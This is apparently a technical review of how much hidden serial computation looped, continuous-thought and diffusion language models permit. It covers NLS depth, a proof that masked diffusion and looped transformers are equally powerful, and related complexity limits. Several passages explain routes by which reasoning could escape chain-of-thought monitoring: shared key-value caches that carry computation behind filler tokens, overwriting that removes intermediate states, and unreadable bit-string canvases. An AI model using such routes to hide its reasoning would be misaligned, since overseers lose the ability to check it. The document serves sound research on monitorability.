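
The last condition rules out models that pass English from step to step but use it purely as a code for their vectors. A developer could build one by training one network to translate hidden states into long paragraphs of English and another to translate them back. The paragraphs might look sensible, but the model would work much as COCONUT does.

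Sheffield and colleagues also require that training not send an error signal back through the state, though they think this already follows from these conditions. In an ordinary language model, the random choice of a token blocks that signal. COCONUT's thoughts meet neither this requirement nor the second condition.

The rule is designed not to depend on how readable the text turns out to be. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because the rule gives an answer before training, and they also want companies to measure directly how well they can monitor a finished model.

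NLS depth also uses more powerful gates. Any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one counts as a single step, and the circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ gates. With these gates and careful optimisation, Sheffield and colleagues get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand and got 5,728 from the calculator. Models can therefore be compared only when their depths come from the same method, and an NLS depth of a few thousand is not comparable with the 608,016 for DiffusionGemma.

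For a standard transformer, the approximate formula is

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in a hidden state and S the length of the text in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "rounded up". Each layer has to carry out four sums over lists of about d values, two in its attention part and two in the part that transforms each position separately. This accounts for the 4. One of those lists is four times as long, which takes two extra rounds. Attention also compares vectors of about 128 values, in seven rounds, and adds up results from all S positions. Smaller operations take about eight more, and 2 + 7 + 8 = 17.

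For a model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and text length are 12 and 17. Each layer therefore has a depth of 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82, and the whole pass has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. The table applies the rule to several designs built from this network.

| Design | Longest path with no interpretable state | NLS depth |
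|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, written chain of thought | One pass | 4,920 |
| Looped, whole network run twice per token | Two passes | 9,840 |
| Continuous thought, 1,000 thoughts | 1,000 passes | 4,920,000 |
| Diffusion with tokens only, any number of steps | One pass | 4,920 |
| Diffusion with tokens and vectors, 48 steps | 48 passes | 236,160 |

These calculations are for an invented model, but they give a sense of scale. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. They find that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If that continues while training budgets grow fivefold a year, depth will double only every three to four years. Running the whole network twice per token would double depth immediately. A thousand continuous thoughts would double it about ten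 times, which would take 30 to 40 years of ordinary scaling at that rate.

### Where repetition adds less depth than it seems to

These figures count each pass in full, which is right only if the repeated steps can't be combined into fewer. In some models they can. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates a hidden state at every token, but the updates are simple enough to combine in parallel, much as a circuit adds up a long list of numbers in pairs. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give Mamba only a moderately higher depth than a comparable transformer.

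Nobody knows how to do the same for repeated transformer layers in general, and complexity theorists doubt that extra width can usually make up for lost depth. So as far as anyone can tell, repetition adds serial depth in the designs compared here, although repetition doesn't always add it.

A long path can also consist of trivial work. Twice in each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open autoregressive model, runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, and together they add about 12,200, which is most of the model's total depth. The rescaling involves no learned parameters and can't hide a plan. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better version might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

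Hidden ability can also be measured directly, by testing what models can do without writing anything down, but the result depends on how much the testers train the model on the test. With too little training, a model may fail to show what it can do, and with too much it may pick up new abilities. Depth avoids this problem, but it measures only how much hidden serial computation a design allows.

### When loops share a memory

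Running a network twice per token only doubles its depth, because the loops end when the model writes the next token. A small change to how the model stores its attention keys and values removes this limit.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer stored at earlier positions. The store therefore gives information no way back down to lower layers, and the longest opaque path is one stack of layers. (The same reasoning covers a diffusion model that reuses stored keys and values from an earlier denoising step, as long as each layer reads only its own.)

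A looped transformer has the same limit if it stores a separate set of keys and values for every loop. This uses a lot of memory, so the Huginn paper by Geiping and colleagues also describes a version in which loops share storage. Suppose a model runs eight loops per token but has only four slots at each position. Loop 5 overwrites the keys and values from loop 1, loop 6 overwrites those from loop 2, and so on. On the next token, loop 1 reads the first slot, which now holds the keys and values from loop 5.

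Information has now moved from a late loop back to an early one without passing through a written token. The new token's loop 1 can build on it. By loop 5, the result is four loops deeper and back in the first slot, where the next token can use it. Each token adds about four loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens the longest opaque path is about 4,000 loops long, although no single token had more than eight.

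The model still writes readable tokens, but the calculation no longer has to pass through them. It could write filler while the calculation continued in the cache. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that in this variant NLS depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This doesn't show that a trained model would use such a path, but a loop count alone is evidently not enough to determine how deep a looped model is.

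News reports claimed that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, uses "recurrent depth", which would make it a looped transformer. Kahn's Fortune article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026), covers the reaction and OpenAI's reply that it is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. The architecture remains unconfirmed, and Raschka, who writes about machine learning, suggests that The Information may have misunderstood the technique in its original report. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation graph "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted by Sheffield and colleagues. That would rule out dozens of passes through a full-sized network but allow a few loops of a shallower one. It is also unclear from the quote whether he meant the depth for one token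 or for a whole response, which would matter if the loops shared a cache. Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They note that its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, and that extra depth could be part of the reason, though the cause is unclear.

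### The disagreement over diffusion

Both groups give models like LLaDA and Dream a low opaque depth, because only tokens pass between their denoising steps. They disagree about DiffusionGemma. Sheffield and colleagues count it as deep because its self-conditioning vectors are mixtures of embeddings, which the rule doesn't count as readable. Engels and colleagues argue that its bottleneck can be treated as readable, mainly because the model performs as well when each vector keeps only a few probable tokens.

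The disagreement is more about how to decide what is interpretable than about the facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested two approaches: researchers can try to answer questions about the model's reasoning from a state alone, or they can ask whether training pushed that state towards human language. Engels and colleagues experimented on a finished model, but NLS depth depends only on the design and the training recipe, so no experiment on DiffusionGemma could change it. Even the trimmed vectors would not count as interpretable, because they are still weighted mixtures of tokens, which do not occur in ordinary text.

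Sheffield and colleagues consider the work on DiffusionGemma worthwhile, but they doubt that inspecting a model's internals can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect this inspection to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues concede much of this. Their results depend on how Google built and trained this model, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes could make a successor's vectors much more opaque. They also acknowledge that calling the vectors interpretable could wrongly suggest that hidden reasoning is harmless.

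The two ratios are useful for different decisions. The 1.1 ratio is more informative for judging whether DiffusionGemma itself performs long hidden calculations, because an experiment on that model is better evidence than a general rule. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model of the same design has no such experiment. The design would allow the greater depth but would not guarantee that the vectors stay readable.

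Sheffield and colleagues also have reservations about their low figure for token-only diffusion. A diffusion model works on the whole canvas at once, so its intermediate states may look garbled even though they consist of ordinary words. The researchers suspect that this reasoning will be substantially less legible than a normal chain of thought, and that large amounts of reinforcement learning would widen the gap.

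For this reason they discuss a stricter rule, under which a state counts as interpretable only if the model writes few tokens per pass. They would accept a sentence at a time but not 10,000 tokens. A canvas of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, is between the two. If the rule excluded it, the figure for the model in the table would rise from 4,920 to 314,880 after 64 denoising steps. They left the stricter rule out of their main definition because they don't currently expect it to make a difference. They also mention an argument against it, which is that a model with very few tokens to write has more incentive to pack hidden meanings into each one.

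Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own measure, opaque serial depth. Even when a model's intermediate states are readable, they may not show how it got from one to the next. A written chain of thought often does, because models learned from text in which people explain their steps. A diffusion model could have the same opaque serial depth as a model that writes a chain of thought, but still not explain its steps in this way.

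The low figure also depends on someone being able to see the intermediate canvases. If the sampler can overwrite tokens, some tokens that carried the calculation may be missing from the finished text. For a monitor who receives only that text, the unread serial computation spans all the denoising steps, even if the model passes only words between them. To benefit from the readable bottleneck, the developer would have to save the canvas after every step and give the monitor all of these canvases to read.

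## The proof that masked diffusion and looped transformers have equal power

A design's depth limits how long its hidden calculation can be, but doesn't determine which problems the model could solve with that calculation. Svete and Sabharwal prove that, in an idealised setting, a masked diffusion model and a padded looped transformer (PLT) can solve the same problems in the same number of steps, as long as the diffusion model has somewhat more room to write. Their theorem is the best available support for applying results about looped models to diffusion models. However, it only shows that suitable weights exist, and its diffusion model differs slightly from LLaDA.

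### The two models in the proof

The task is to answer yes or no about an input of N symbols, for instance whether it contains an even number of ones. The diffusion model receives the input followed by a canvas of masks, works on the canvas for T steps, and gives its answer in the last position. Generating text has different limits. Feng and colleagues had earlier shown that a masked diffusion model may need a number of steps proportional to the length of the text to generate strings that obey even fairly simple rules.

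Svete and Sabharwal divide each denoising step between two transformers. A planner reads the input and the canvas and picks positions. A predictor then fills in those positions all at once, leaving the others unchanged. In LLaDA, the sampler chooses the positions by keeping guesses at random or by confidence. The planner in the proof can also resample, which means picking a position that already holds a symbol so that the predictor overwrites it.

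The looped model runs its block of layers T times over the input and some blank positions, which serve as working space. Because a diffusion model samples its tokens and an ordinary looped model is deterministic, Svete and Sabharwal also feed random noise into the looped model at every loop.

All these transformers have constant precision, meaning they use a fixed number of bits for each number. Their width D, the number of values in a hidden state, grows in proportion to log N. It has to grow at least this fast for the model to tell N positions apart. For example, labels for 1,024 positions take 10 bits. Because the width changes with the input length, each length has its own network. To prevent answers from being stored in the weights, Svete and Sabharwal require that a single program with very little memory can write out the network for any length.

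### How each model copies the other

Let MDM[T, B] stand for the problems that masked diffusion models can solve in T steps with B canvas positions, and PLT[T, B] for those that looped transformers can solve in T loops with B blanks. The theorem is

MDM[T, B] ⊆ PLT[T, B]

PLT[T, B] ⊆ MDM[T, (N + B) × D]

where ⊆ means that every problem on the left is also on the right.

The first line is easier to prove. The looped block stacks the planner and the predictor. In each loop, it computes which positions the planner would pick and how the predictor would score each symbol there. It then adds the noise to the scores and picks the symbol with the highest result, which is equivalent to sampling from the predictor's probabilities. The hidden state carries this choice to the next loop. T denoising steps therefore become T loops, and the model needs no extra positions.

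For the second line, a diffusion model has to copy a looped one, whose state consists of vectors, while passing on nothing but symbols. It does this by giving every number in the state its own canvas position. Suppose the state covers three positions with four numbers each, all 0 or 1 as in the proof:

0110, 1001, 1100

The diffusion model writes this as the twelve symbols 011010011100. At the next step, it uses attention to collect each position's four symbols and rebuilds the vectors. It then runs the looped block once and writes the twelve new values over the old ones. A state with N + B positions and D numbers at each takes (N + B) × D symbols, which is why the theorem has a factor of D.

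In the proof, D grows only as log N, so the extra room is modest, but in real models it would be enormous. Even at 18 bits per token, a diffusion model would need 1,821 tokens to copy a single vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers, and about 466,000 to copy the vectors at 256 positions, which is far more than any practical canvas holds. A practical diffusion model could therefore match a looped one only on problems it can solve while storing much less information.

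The copy also depends on resampling, since the model rewrites its whole canvas at every step. Svete and Sabharwal show that a diffusion model that never overwrites can do the same with T times as many positions, by writing each new state on fresh masks and reading only the latest state. They measure time in rounds, regardless of how many symbols change in each. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) instead counts every revision, so copying a single loop takes (N + B) × D revisions.

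Overwriting matters more when space is limited. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CCDD) studies diffusion models that write in blocks of constant size. Without overwriting, these models can in principle do no more in log N steps than in a single pass. With overwriting and polynomially many steps, a workspace of constant size is enough for any problem in NC¹, a class that includes evaluating nested true-or-false expressions. The two results allow very different numbers of steps, so they don't show that overwriting lets a model solve more problems overall. A model that writes one new token at a time can also solve the NC¹ problems, but it uses more space with each token.

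### What a given number of steps can solve

The equivalence let Svete and Sabharwal apply existing theoretical results on looped transformers to masked diffusion. Like the depth measures, those results are stated in terms of circuits, but here the gates perform logical operations on bits.

AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at constant depth. A gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length N (as N² or N³, but not as 2ᴺ). ACᵈ allows a depth proportional to (log N)ᵈ. For an input of 1,024 symbols, log₂ N is 10, so AC¹ allows a depth of some multiple of 10 and AC² some multiple of 100. TCᵈ adds gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs exceeds a threshold.

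NC contains these classes for every d. It consists of the problems that many processors can solve together in very few rounds. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, whether or not the work can be split among processors. NC lies inside P, and most theorists believe that P is larger, but nobody has proved it.

Given a polynomial number of canvas positions, masked diffusion models in this setting can solve:

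- exactly AC⁰ in a constant number of steps, which is no more than a padded transformer can do in one pass;
- exactly ACᵈ in about (log N)ᵈ steps, and so all of NC as d increases;
- nothing outside P in polynomially many steps.

(Strictly, these are the versions of AC⁰ and ACᵈ in which a simple program can produce the circuit for each input length.)

The upper limit of P comes from a further simulation, in which a chain of thought copies a diffusion model by writing out its canvas one symbol at a time. A diffusion model can also copy a chain of thought by filling in one position per step, so with polynomially many steps it can solve everything in P, as a chain of thought can. This second simulation is wasteful, using 40,100 canvas positions (100 + 200²) for an input of 100 symbols and a chain of 100 steps. Nearly all of these positions are used to imitate left-to-right attention in a model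 whose attention runs both ways.

The results on looped transformers go back to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), which separates the contributions of blanks and loops. Blanks add width, so a model with 100² = 10,000 of them can check whether any symbol occurs twice in a text of 100 symbols by assigning each blank a pair of positions and making all the comparisons at once. Loops add depth. With about log N loops, a model can determine whether a network has a route between two points, because each round can double the length of the routes it has found. The paper proves that a transformer with polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ without looping and exactly those in TCᵈ with about (log N)ᵈ loops.

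They get TC where Svete and Sabharwal get AC because they let the precision grow with log N. TC's threshold gates depend on counting, and a fixed number of bits can't store an exact count over a long input. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) confirm that precision makes the difference, with constant precision giving ACᵈ and growing precision giving TCᵈ. This holds for both standard idealisations of attention and for any model width, provided the model has enough bits to tell positions apart. For diffusion models with growing precision, Svete and Sabharwal only conjecture that the limit would be ACᵈ or a similar class such as TCᵈ.

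### Parity in three rounds

The parity of a string is whether it has an odd or an even number of ones. AC⁰ circuits can't compute it for strings of every length, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984, so a constant number of denoising steps is not enough in this setting. About log₂ N steps are enough. Given the string 10110100, for example, the model pairs up neighbouring symbols in each round and writes 1 for a pair with an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

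- Round 1: the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 00 give 1010.
- Round 2: the pairs 10 and 10 give 11.
- Round 3: the pair 11 gives 0.

The final 0 means "even", which is correct because the string has four ones. The model has written 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 symbols in three rounds. A chain of thought would read the string from left to right and write the running answer after each symbol, giving 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 in eight steps. For 1,024 symbols, the diffusion model needs 10 rounds and the chain of thought needs 1,024 steps, although they write almost the same number of symbols (1,023 and 1,024).

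The same halving works for every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Each input symbol acts as a table that gives the machine's next state for each current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one table of the same kind. A given machine has finitely many possible tables, so the model can represent each with a single symbol, and a canvas of N positions is enough without the factor of D. Svete and Sabharwal adapted this from a construction for looped transformers in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

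A chain of thought with only log N steps can't match masked diffusion or looped transformers. Ten binary steps allow 1,024 different chains, and in general log₂ N binary steps allow N. That is few enough for a wide, shallow circuit to check every chain at once and find the one the model would have written, so the chain adds nothing that a shallow circuit couldn't do. A canvas of N binary symbols has 2ᴺ possible contents, which is far too many to check this way.

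At constant precision, this keeps short chains of thought within AC⁰, so they can't solve parity, which diffusion can solve in log N steps. At growing precision the limit is TC⁰, which contains parity. Svete and Sabharwal therefore use regular languages that are as hard as anything in NC¹, such as tracking five cups through N rearrangements. Their argument assumes that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproved. The comparison lets the diffusion model write N symbols but the chain of thought only log N. With N steps, a chain of thought can also track the cups.

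Some problems don't seem to allow this kind of halving. In the circuit value problem, the model receives a diagram of a logic circuit and its inputs and must find one gate's output. If the circuit is a long chain in which each gate depends on the one before, there may be no way to start in the middle. The problem is P-complete, meaning that every problem in P can be easily translated into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give one for all of P, and NC would equal P. Linear programming and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence are also P-complete. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that ordinary chain of thought is more efficient for such problems, since an autoregressive model can reuse its stored keys and values.

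Planning in Markov decision processes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of reasoning that no shallow circuit can do, belongs to this group. If P is larger than NC, neither a looped nor a diffusion model can do such planning in general within (log N)ᵈ steps, for any d. DiffusionGemma's limit of 48 steps per block is a constant, which is even stricter. But these theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't rule out that 48 steps are enough for a worrying plan of moderate size.

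### Continuous thoughts and the role of chance

Xu and Sato (2025) include COCONUT in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They represent a calculation as a diagram in which each operation depends on earlier ones. A chain of thought does the operations one by one, so the number of steps grows with the number of operations. A looped or continuous-thought model can do all the operations on one level at once, so the number of steps grows with the number of levels. For example, the diagram for the parity of eight symbols has seven operations on three levels.

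Xu and Sato prove that with (log N)ᵏ steps, looped and continuous-thought models can both solve exactly the problems in ACᵏ at constant precision and exactly those in TCᵏ at growing precision. With the same number of steps, a chain of thought can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. They prove this limit by cutting the chain into stretches of log N steps. A constant-depth circuit can replace each stretch, so the total depth is proportional to the number of stretches, (log N)ᵏ⁻¹.

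| Number of steps | Masked diffusion; looped at constant precision | Looped at growing precision | Chain of thought at growing precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC⁰ | TC⁰ | Within TC⁰ |
| log N | AC¹ | TC¹ | Within TC⁰ |
| (log N)² | AC² | TC² | Within TC¹ |
| Polynomial in N | P | P | P |

The two papers use the same class names but make different assumptions, so together they don't show that COCONUT and masked diffusion are also equivalent. Xu and Sato let the hidden state grow polynomially with N, so that one continuous thought can hold every result on a level, and they allow unrelated networks for different input lengths. Svete and Sabharwal keep the vectors narrow and do the parallel work in extra blank positions. Hao and colleagues' COCONUT has neither a vector that grows with the problem nor blank positions.

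Xu and Sato also ran experiments. They used looped transformers as the only latent model because they found COCONUT harder to train. One task was to combine a sequence of 64 elements from a mathematical group, which is the same kind of problem as following the cups. The looped model got 0.8% right with four loops and 100% with six, which is log₂ 64. Chain of thought got 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4% with four loops, while chain of thought reached 82.5% with 64 steps. On edit distance (the least editing needed to turn one string into another), the looped model reached 90.7% with eight loops and chain of thought reached 94.8% with 64 steps. The looped models evidently learned to work in parallel, but they were small and trained on one task at a time, some with a curriculum of gradually harder examples.

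Chain of thought has its own advantage because it samples its tokens, which lets it use randomized methods. The latent models that Xu and Sato define compute everything between output tokens deterministically. The difference matters for problems such as estimating how many ways there are to make a long logical formula true. For some kinds of formula, a computer can get a good estimate quickly by trying random cases, but nobody knows an equally good method that doesn't use randomness. The advantage therefore rests on another unproved assumption, that randomness really does help with such problems. In an experiment on colouring graphs, the chain of thought produced valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model kept returning to a small subset.

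Diffusion models sample tokens between steps and also work in parallel, so they might combine both advantages. Xu and Sato leave this to future work. The equivalence also depends on the noise that Svete and Sabharwal add to their looped transformers, because without it the looped model could not copy a diffusion model's random choices. Svete and Sabharwal remark that a standard looped model would have to keep all possible continuations in its state until the end, whereas a diffusion model can settle on one early and build on it.

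### Equal power without equal concealment

The theorem covers only the answer, the number of steps and the amount of room, so two models that are equal under it can leave very different evidence of how they solved a problem. A diffusion model that computes the parity of 10110100 writes the seven intermediate symbols on its canvas, where anyone who keeps a record can check them. A looped transformer that copies this model goes through the same three rounds but holds the seven symbols in its hidden states and outputs only the answer.

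The tokens a masked diffusion model writes don't have to be readable language. When the model copies a looped transformer, it fills its canvas with strings such as 011010011100, which are the raw contents of hidden states. A monitor could read every symbol and understand no more than it would from the hidden-state vectors. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, such a canvas would not count as interpretable, so the model's NLS depth would cover all T steps even though it passes on only tokens. Token-only diffusion has low opaque depth because of how developers train it, since the token bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee readable contents.

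Resampling also lets the model in the proof remove its intermediate states from the finished text, as DiffusionGemma can with its provisional tokens. The extreme case is the small-workspace result in the LED paper by Zhou and colleagues, where a model could carry out a polynomial-length calculation by repeatedly rewriting a few positions, and the finished text would hold only the last few symbols.

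None of this makes it likely that a trained model would write in bits, and Svete and Sabharwal expect training to make this less likely. A masked diffusion model trains on partly masked human text, so people can understand its sub-tasks, and they think this makes its training easier to interpret and control. They point out that a looped model learns only from the final prediction and has to develop its own intermediate steps. Their argument is plausible for a model fresh from pre-training, but weaker after heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes.

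### From the proof to trained models

Svete and Sabharwal acknowledge that part of the computation in their proof happens outside the transformer, in the positional encodings that tell it where each symbol stands. On an input of N symbols, canvas position k in the second half of the parity construction has to read canvas positions 2k − N − 1 and 2k − N. With eight symbols, position 5 reads positions 1 and 2, and position 7 reads positions 5 and 6. A transformer with constant precision can't divide, find remainders or even work out the binary form of its own position, so the construction supplies such facts in the encodings. This is standard in the field, and other proofs supply far more, sometimes an entire circuit. But real models aren't given precomputed facts like these for each problem.

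The planner is idealised as well. It always picks the right positions, and the predictor always fills them correctly. Svete and Sabharwal prove that one transformer can do both jobs by unmasking the positions where it is most confident, which is how many practical samplers work. But their construction lowers the model's confidence at positions the planner would unmask later, so confidence sets the order of unmasking and no longer estimates how likely a symbol is to be right. Ordinary training rewards accurate probabilities, and they also prove that a model with perfect probabilities and a random order of unmasking can't solve problems outside AC⁰, however many steps it takes.

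The proof also doesn't cover learning. Svete and Sabharwal know of no result on whether training can find the functions that their planner needs. They point to discouraging earlier work, which found that transformers have trouble learning modular counting, where changing a single symbol changes the answer. They ran no experiments, and they found hardly any earlier work that trained masked diffusion models on formal languages of this kind.

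Some practical evidence suggests that overwriting helps. In LED, Zhou and colleagues gave a masked diffusion model a draft that it can revise several times before it commits any tokens. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned this way scored an average of 7.7 points higher across eight benchmarks than with standard masked fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.4 points higher. However, the revisions require extra passes at every step, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the freedom to overwrite. The benchmarks also cover mathematics, code and science, where nobody knows how many serial steps a problem requires. Testing the theorem's predictions would require training diffusion models on tasks like parity and checking whether the number of steps they need grows with log N.

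## Whether a well-trained diffusion model gains power from more steps

The equivalence theorem shows that a masked diffusion model can match a looped transformer if it has suitable weights. But models are trained to predict hidden tokens accurately, which can conflict with learning those weights. In the same paper, Svete and Sabharwal prove that a diffusion model gains no power from steps after the first if it predicts every hidden token perfectly and fills in positions in a random order. This is the strongest formal objection to applying results about looped models to diffusion models, because looped models have a different training target. How far the proof applies to real diffusion models depends on how closely they fit its assumptions.

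### Why a perfect model doesn't need its steps

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Uniform unmasking: at each step, the sampler picks the positions to fill uniformly at random.
- Perfect approximation: for every possible partly masked canvas, the network gives exactly the right probabilities for each hidden symbol.

A model that meets both conditions can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth logic circuits can solve. For transformers with growing precision, the limit is TC⁰.

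The parity example shows why. Given the prompt 10110100, the model writes four symbols, then two, then the answer, 0. The prompt determines all seven symbols, so the correct probability of a 0 in the last position is 100% even while the whole canvas is masked. A perfect model has to give this probability in its first pass, so it must compute the parity in that pass. A fixed-depth transformer with constant precision can't do this for long strings, so it can't be a perfect model of this task. More generally, a model can only be perfect on problems that it can solve in one pass.

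One pass is enough even if the model makes small errors, as long as the right answer is still the most likely one in the first pass.

Chain of thought avoids the problem because an autoregressive model only learns to predict the answer after the intermediate steps, whereas a masked diffusion model must also learn to predict it when those steps are masked. If training draws the masking probability uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of masked tokens is equally likely, so with a canvas of 256 tokens, about one training example in 257 masks everything except the prompt.

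The proof relies mainly on perfect approximation, but the random order also matters for an imperfect model. If the sampler fills the parity canvas one position at a time in random order, every symbol comes after the ones it depends on in only one of 63 attempts on average. The answer has to come last of seven, and each of the two second-round symbols last of three, so the probability is 1/7 × 1/3 × 1/3. In the other attempts, the network has to do more than one round of the calculation in a single pass.

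### The same limit for diffusion on vectors

*Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) had already proved a similar limit for models that add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to vectors. The network learns the score function, which gives the direction in which the probability density of the noisy data rises fastest. The sampler starts from noise and moves along the score in many small steps. In Liu's setting, the model predicts one token from the n tokens before it. Each vocabulary entry has a region in the vector space, and the region where the vector ends up determines the token.

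The theorem assumes that a single pass of the network is in TC⁰, as it is for standard transformers. It also assumes that the network computes exactly the score function of some distribution whose vectors have an average length of at most 1, and that with infinitely many steps, the correct token is more likely than any other by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the problem the model solves is in TC⁰.

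The proof uses a known result about how quickly diffusion converges. After T steps, the sampler's distribution differs from its limit by at most a constant times

d × (log T)³ / T

where d is the number of dimensions of the vector. This doesn't depend on n, so a fixed number of steps gets close enough however long the prompt is. A fixed number of constant-depth passes still has constant depth. To remove the randomness, the proof runs many copies of the sampler with fixed random seeds and takes a majority vote.

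If the network doesn't have to match any score function, the limit no longer applies. Liu designs a field of forces that guides a point along grooves, and proves that it can carry out any computation. This explains how Zhou and colleagues can claim that continuous diffusion, including their hybrid CCDD, reaches TC¹ as looped transformers do. In their proof, they choose a velocity that copies a loop and need not match the score of any data.

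Trained networks are somewhere between these extremes. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, extend the limit to networks with small errors. They argue more broadly that many important problems require long chains of dependent steps, which wider networks can't replace. They list repeated layers and chain of thought, but not diffusion, among the methods that can solve such problems.

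Their theorem again concerns Gaussian noise and a network whose single pass is in TC⁰. The masked positions must be fixed in advance, and turning the final vectors into an answer must take a constant amount of computation. The average size of the solution vectors must stay within a fixed power of T. Finally, there must be constants T, ε and δ > 0 such that, for every problem size,

c × [D × (log T)³ / T + ε × √(log T)] ≤ 1/2 − δ

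Here c is a universal constant and ε bounds the network's average error in the score. D is roughly the number of independent directions in which acceptable solutions can vary, so it is 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface. If these conditions hold, the problem is in non-uniform TC⁰, meaning a suitable circuit exists for each input length but may be very hard to find.

The first term in the brackets is the error from taking finitely many steps, and the second comes from the network's errors. Increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 100,000 divides the first term by about 22 but raises the second by 29%. If D stays constant and ε is small enough, the same number of steps works for problems of every size.

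Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply if D grows with the problem, or if the network approximates the score poorly or is trained on a different objective. But growth in D wouldn't prove that a model reasons serially, because the model might need the extra steps only to choose among a larger variety of solutions.

Neither theorem covers LLaDA or DiffusionGemma, which corrupt text with masks or random tokens instead of Gaussian noise. DiffusionGemma passes vectors between steps, but they don't follow a Gaussian diffusion process. Liu conjectures that diffusion directly on discrete states stays within TC⁰ however well the network matches the data, because the set of states is finite. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, the equivalence theorem contradicts this conjecture for models whose canvas can grow with the problem. The limit that Svete and Sabharwal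 proved is therefore the relevant one for masked models.

Both papers also cite experiments in which extra steps made little difference. In one, a text diffusion model had similar perplexity with 32 steps as with 1,024. But perplexity measures how predictable tokens are on average, so it can stay the same while the number of correct answers changes.

### Fluent text and correct text

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, analyse this difference for masked diffusion with random unmasking. They define the token error rate as perplexity and the sequence error rate as

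1 − (total probability that the model gives to valid sequences)

A single wrong token makes the whole sequence invalid. If each of 256 tokens independently has a 99% chance of being right, the sequence has only a 7.6% chance of being valid.

Their positive result is about n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. They assume that the network's error is below some ε_learning for every position and every partly masked text. For long enough texts, a number of steps proportional to (n − 1)/εⁿ then brings the logarithm of perplexity to within

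ε_learning + 4ε × log(vocabulary size)

of the best possible value. The number of steps doesn't depend on the length of the text, although it rises steeply with n.

The negative result is about hidden Markov models, which move through a chain of unseen states and produce a token from each. Feng and colleagues prove that for at least one such model, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, the number of diffusion steps has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. For any masking schedule and any network with an error below 1/128, there is a constant C such that CL steps on a text of length L produce an invalid sequence more than half the time. With enough steps and a small enough network error, the diffusion model can make invalid sequences as rare as desired.

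So even a very accurate diffusion model can benefit from more steps. In this theorem, the benefit is that the model's random choices agree with one another. Tokens drawn in the same step can clash, as in the "New Angeles" example. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) shows that, with a suitable schedule, this error falls as 1/T, multiplied by the total mutual information between each token and the rest. On the parity canvas, the prompt already determines every symbol, so a perfect model could write all seven at once without a clash. Needing more steps to avoid such clashes is not evidence of a longer hidden calculation.

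Feng and colleagues trained models on randomly generated n-gram languages and hidden Markov models, using 990,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens for each. With about 64 steps, the masked models matched the perplexity of autoregressive models of the same size and ran 1.57 times as fast. Their sequence error rate fell more slowly as steps increased. At 2,048 steps, the masked models still made sequence errors, while the autoregressive models made none.

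They found a similar contrast in larger models. A masked model trained on web text needed only 32 steps to match the perplexity of GPT-2 medium on texts of 1,024 tokens. Another, with 1.1 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark in about 30 tokens on average. Its accuracy dropped sharply when it had fewer steps than tokens to write, and improved only slightly when it had more. Either clashes between tokens or a need to finish one line of working before starting the next could explain the drop, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

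### Hidden tokens that are too hard to predict

Real models don't meet the assumption of perfect approximation, and for some data no practical model could. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) points out that an autoregressive model learns L prediction problems for a text of L tokens, while a masked diffusion model learns one for every possible pattern of masks, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with L.

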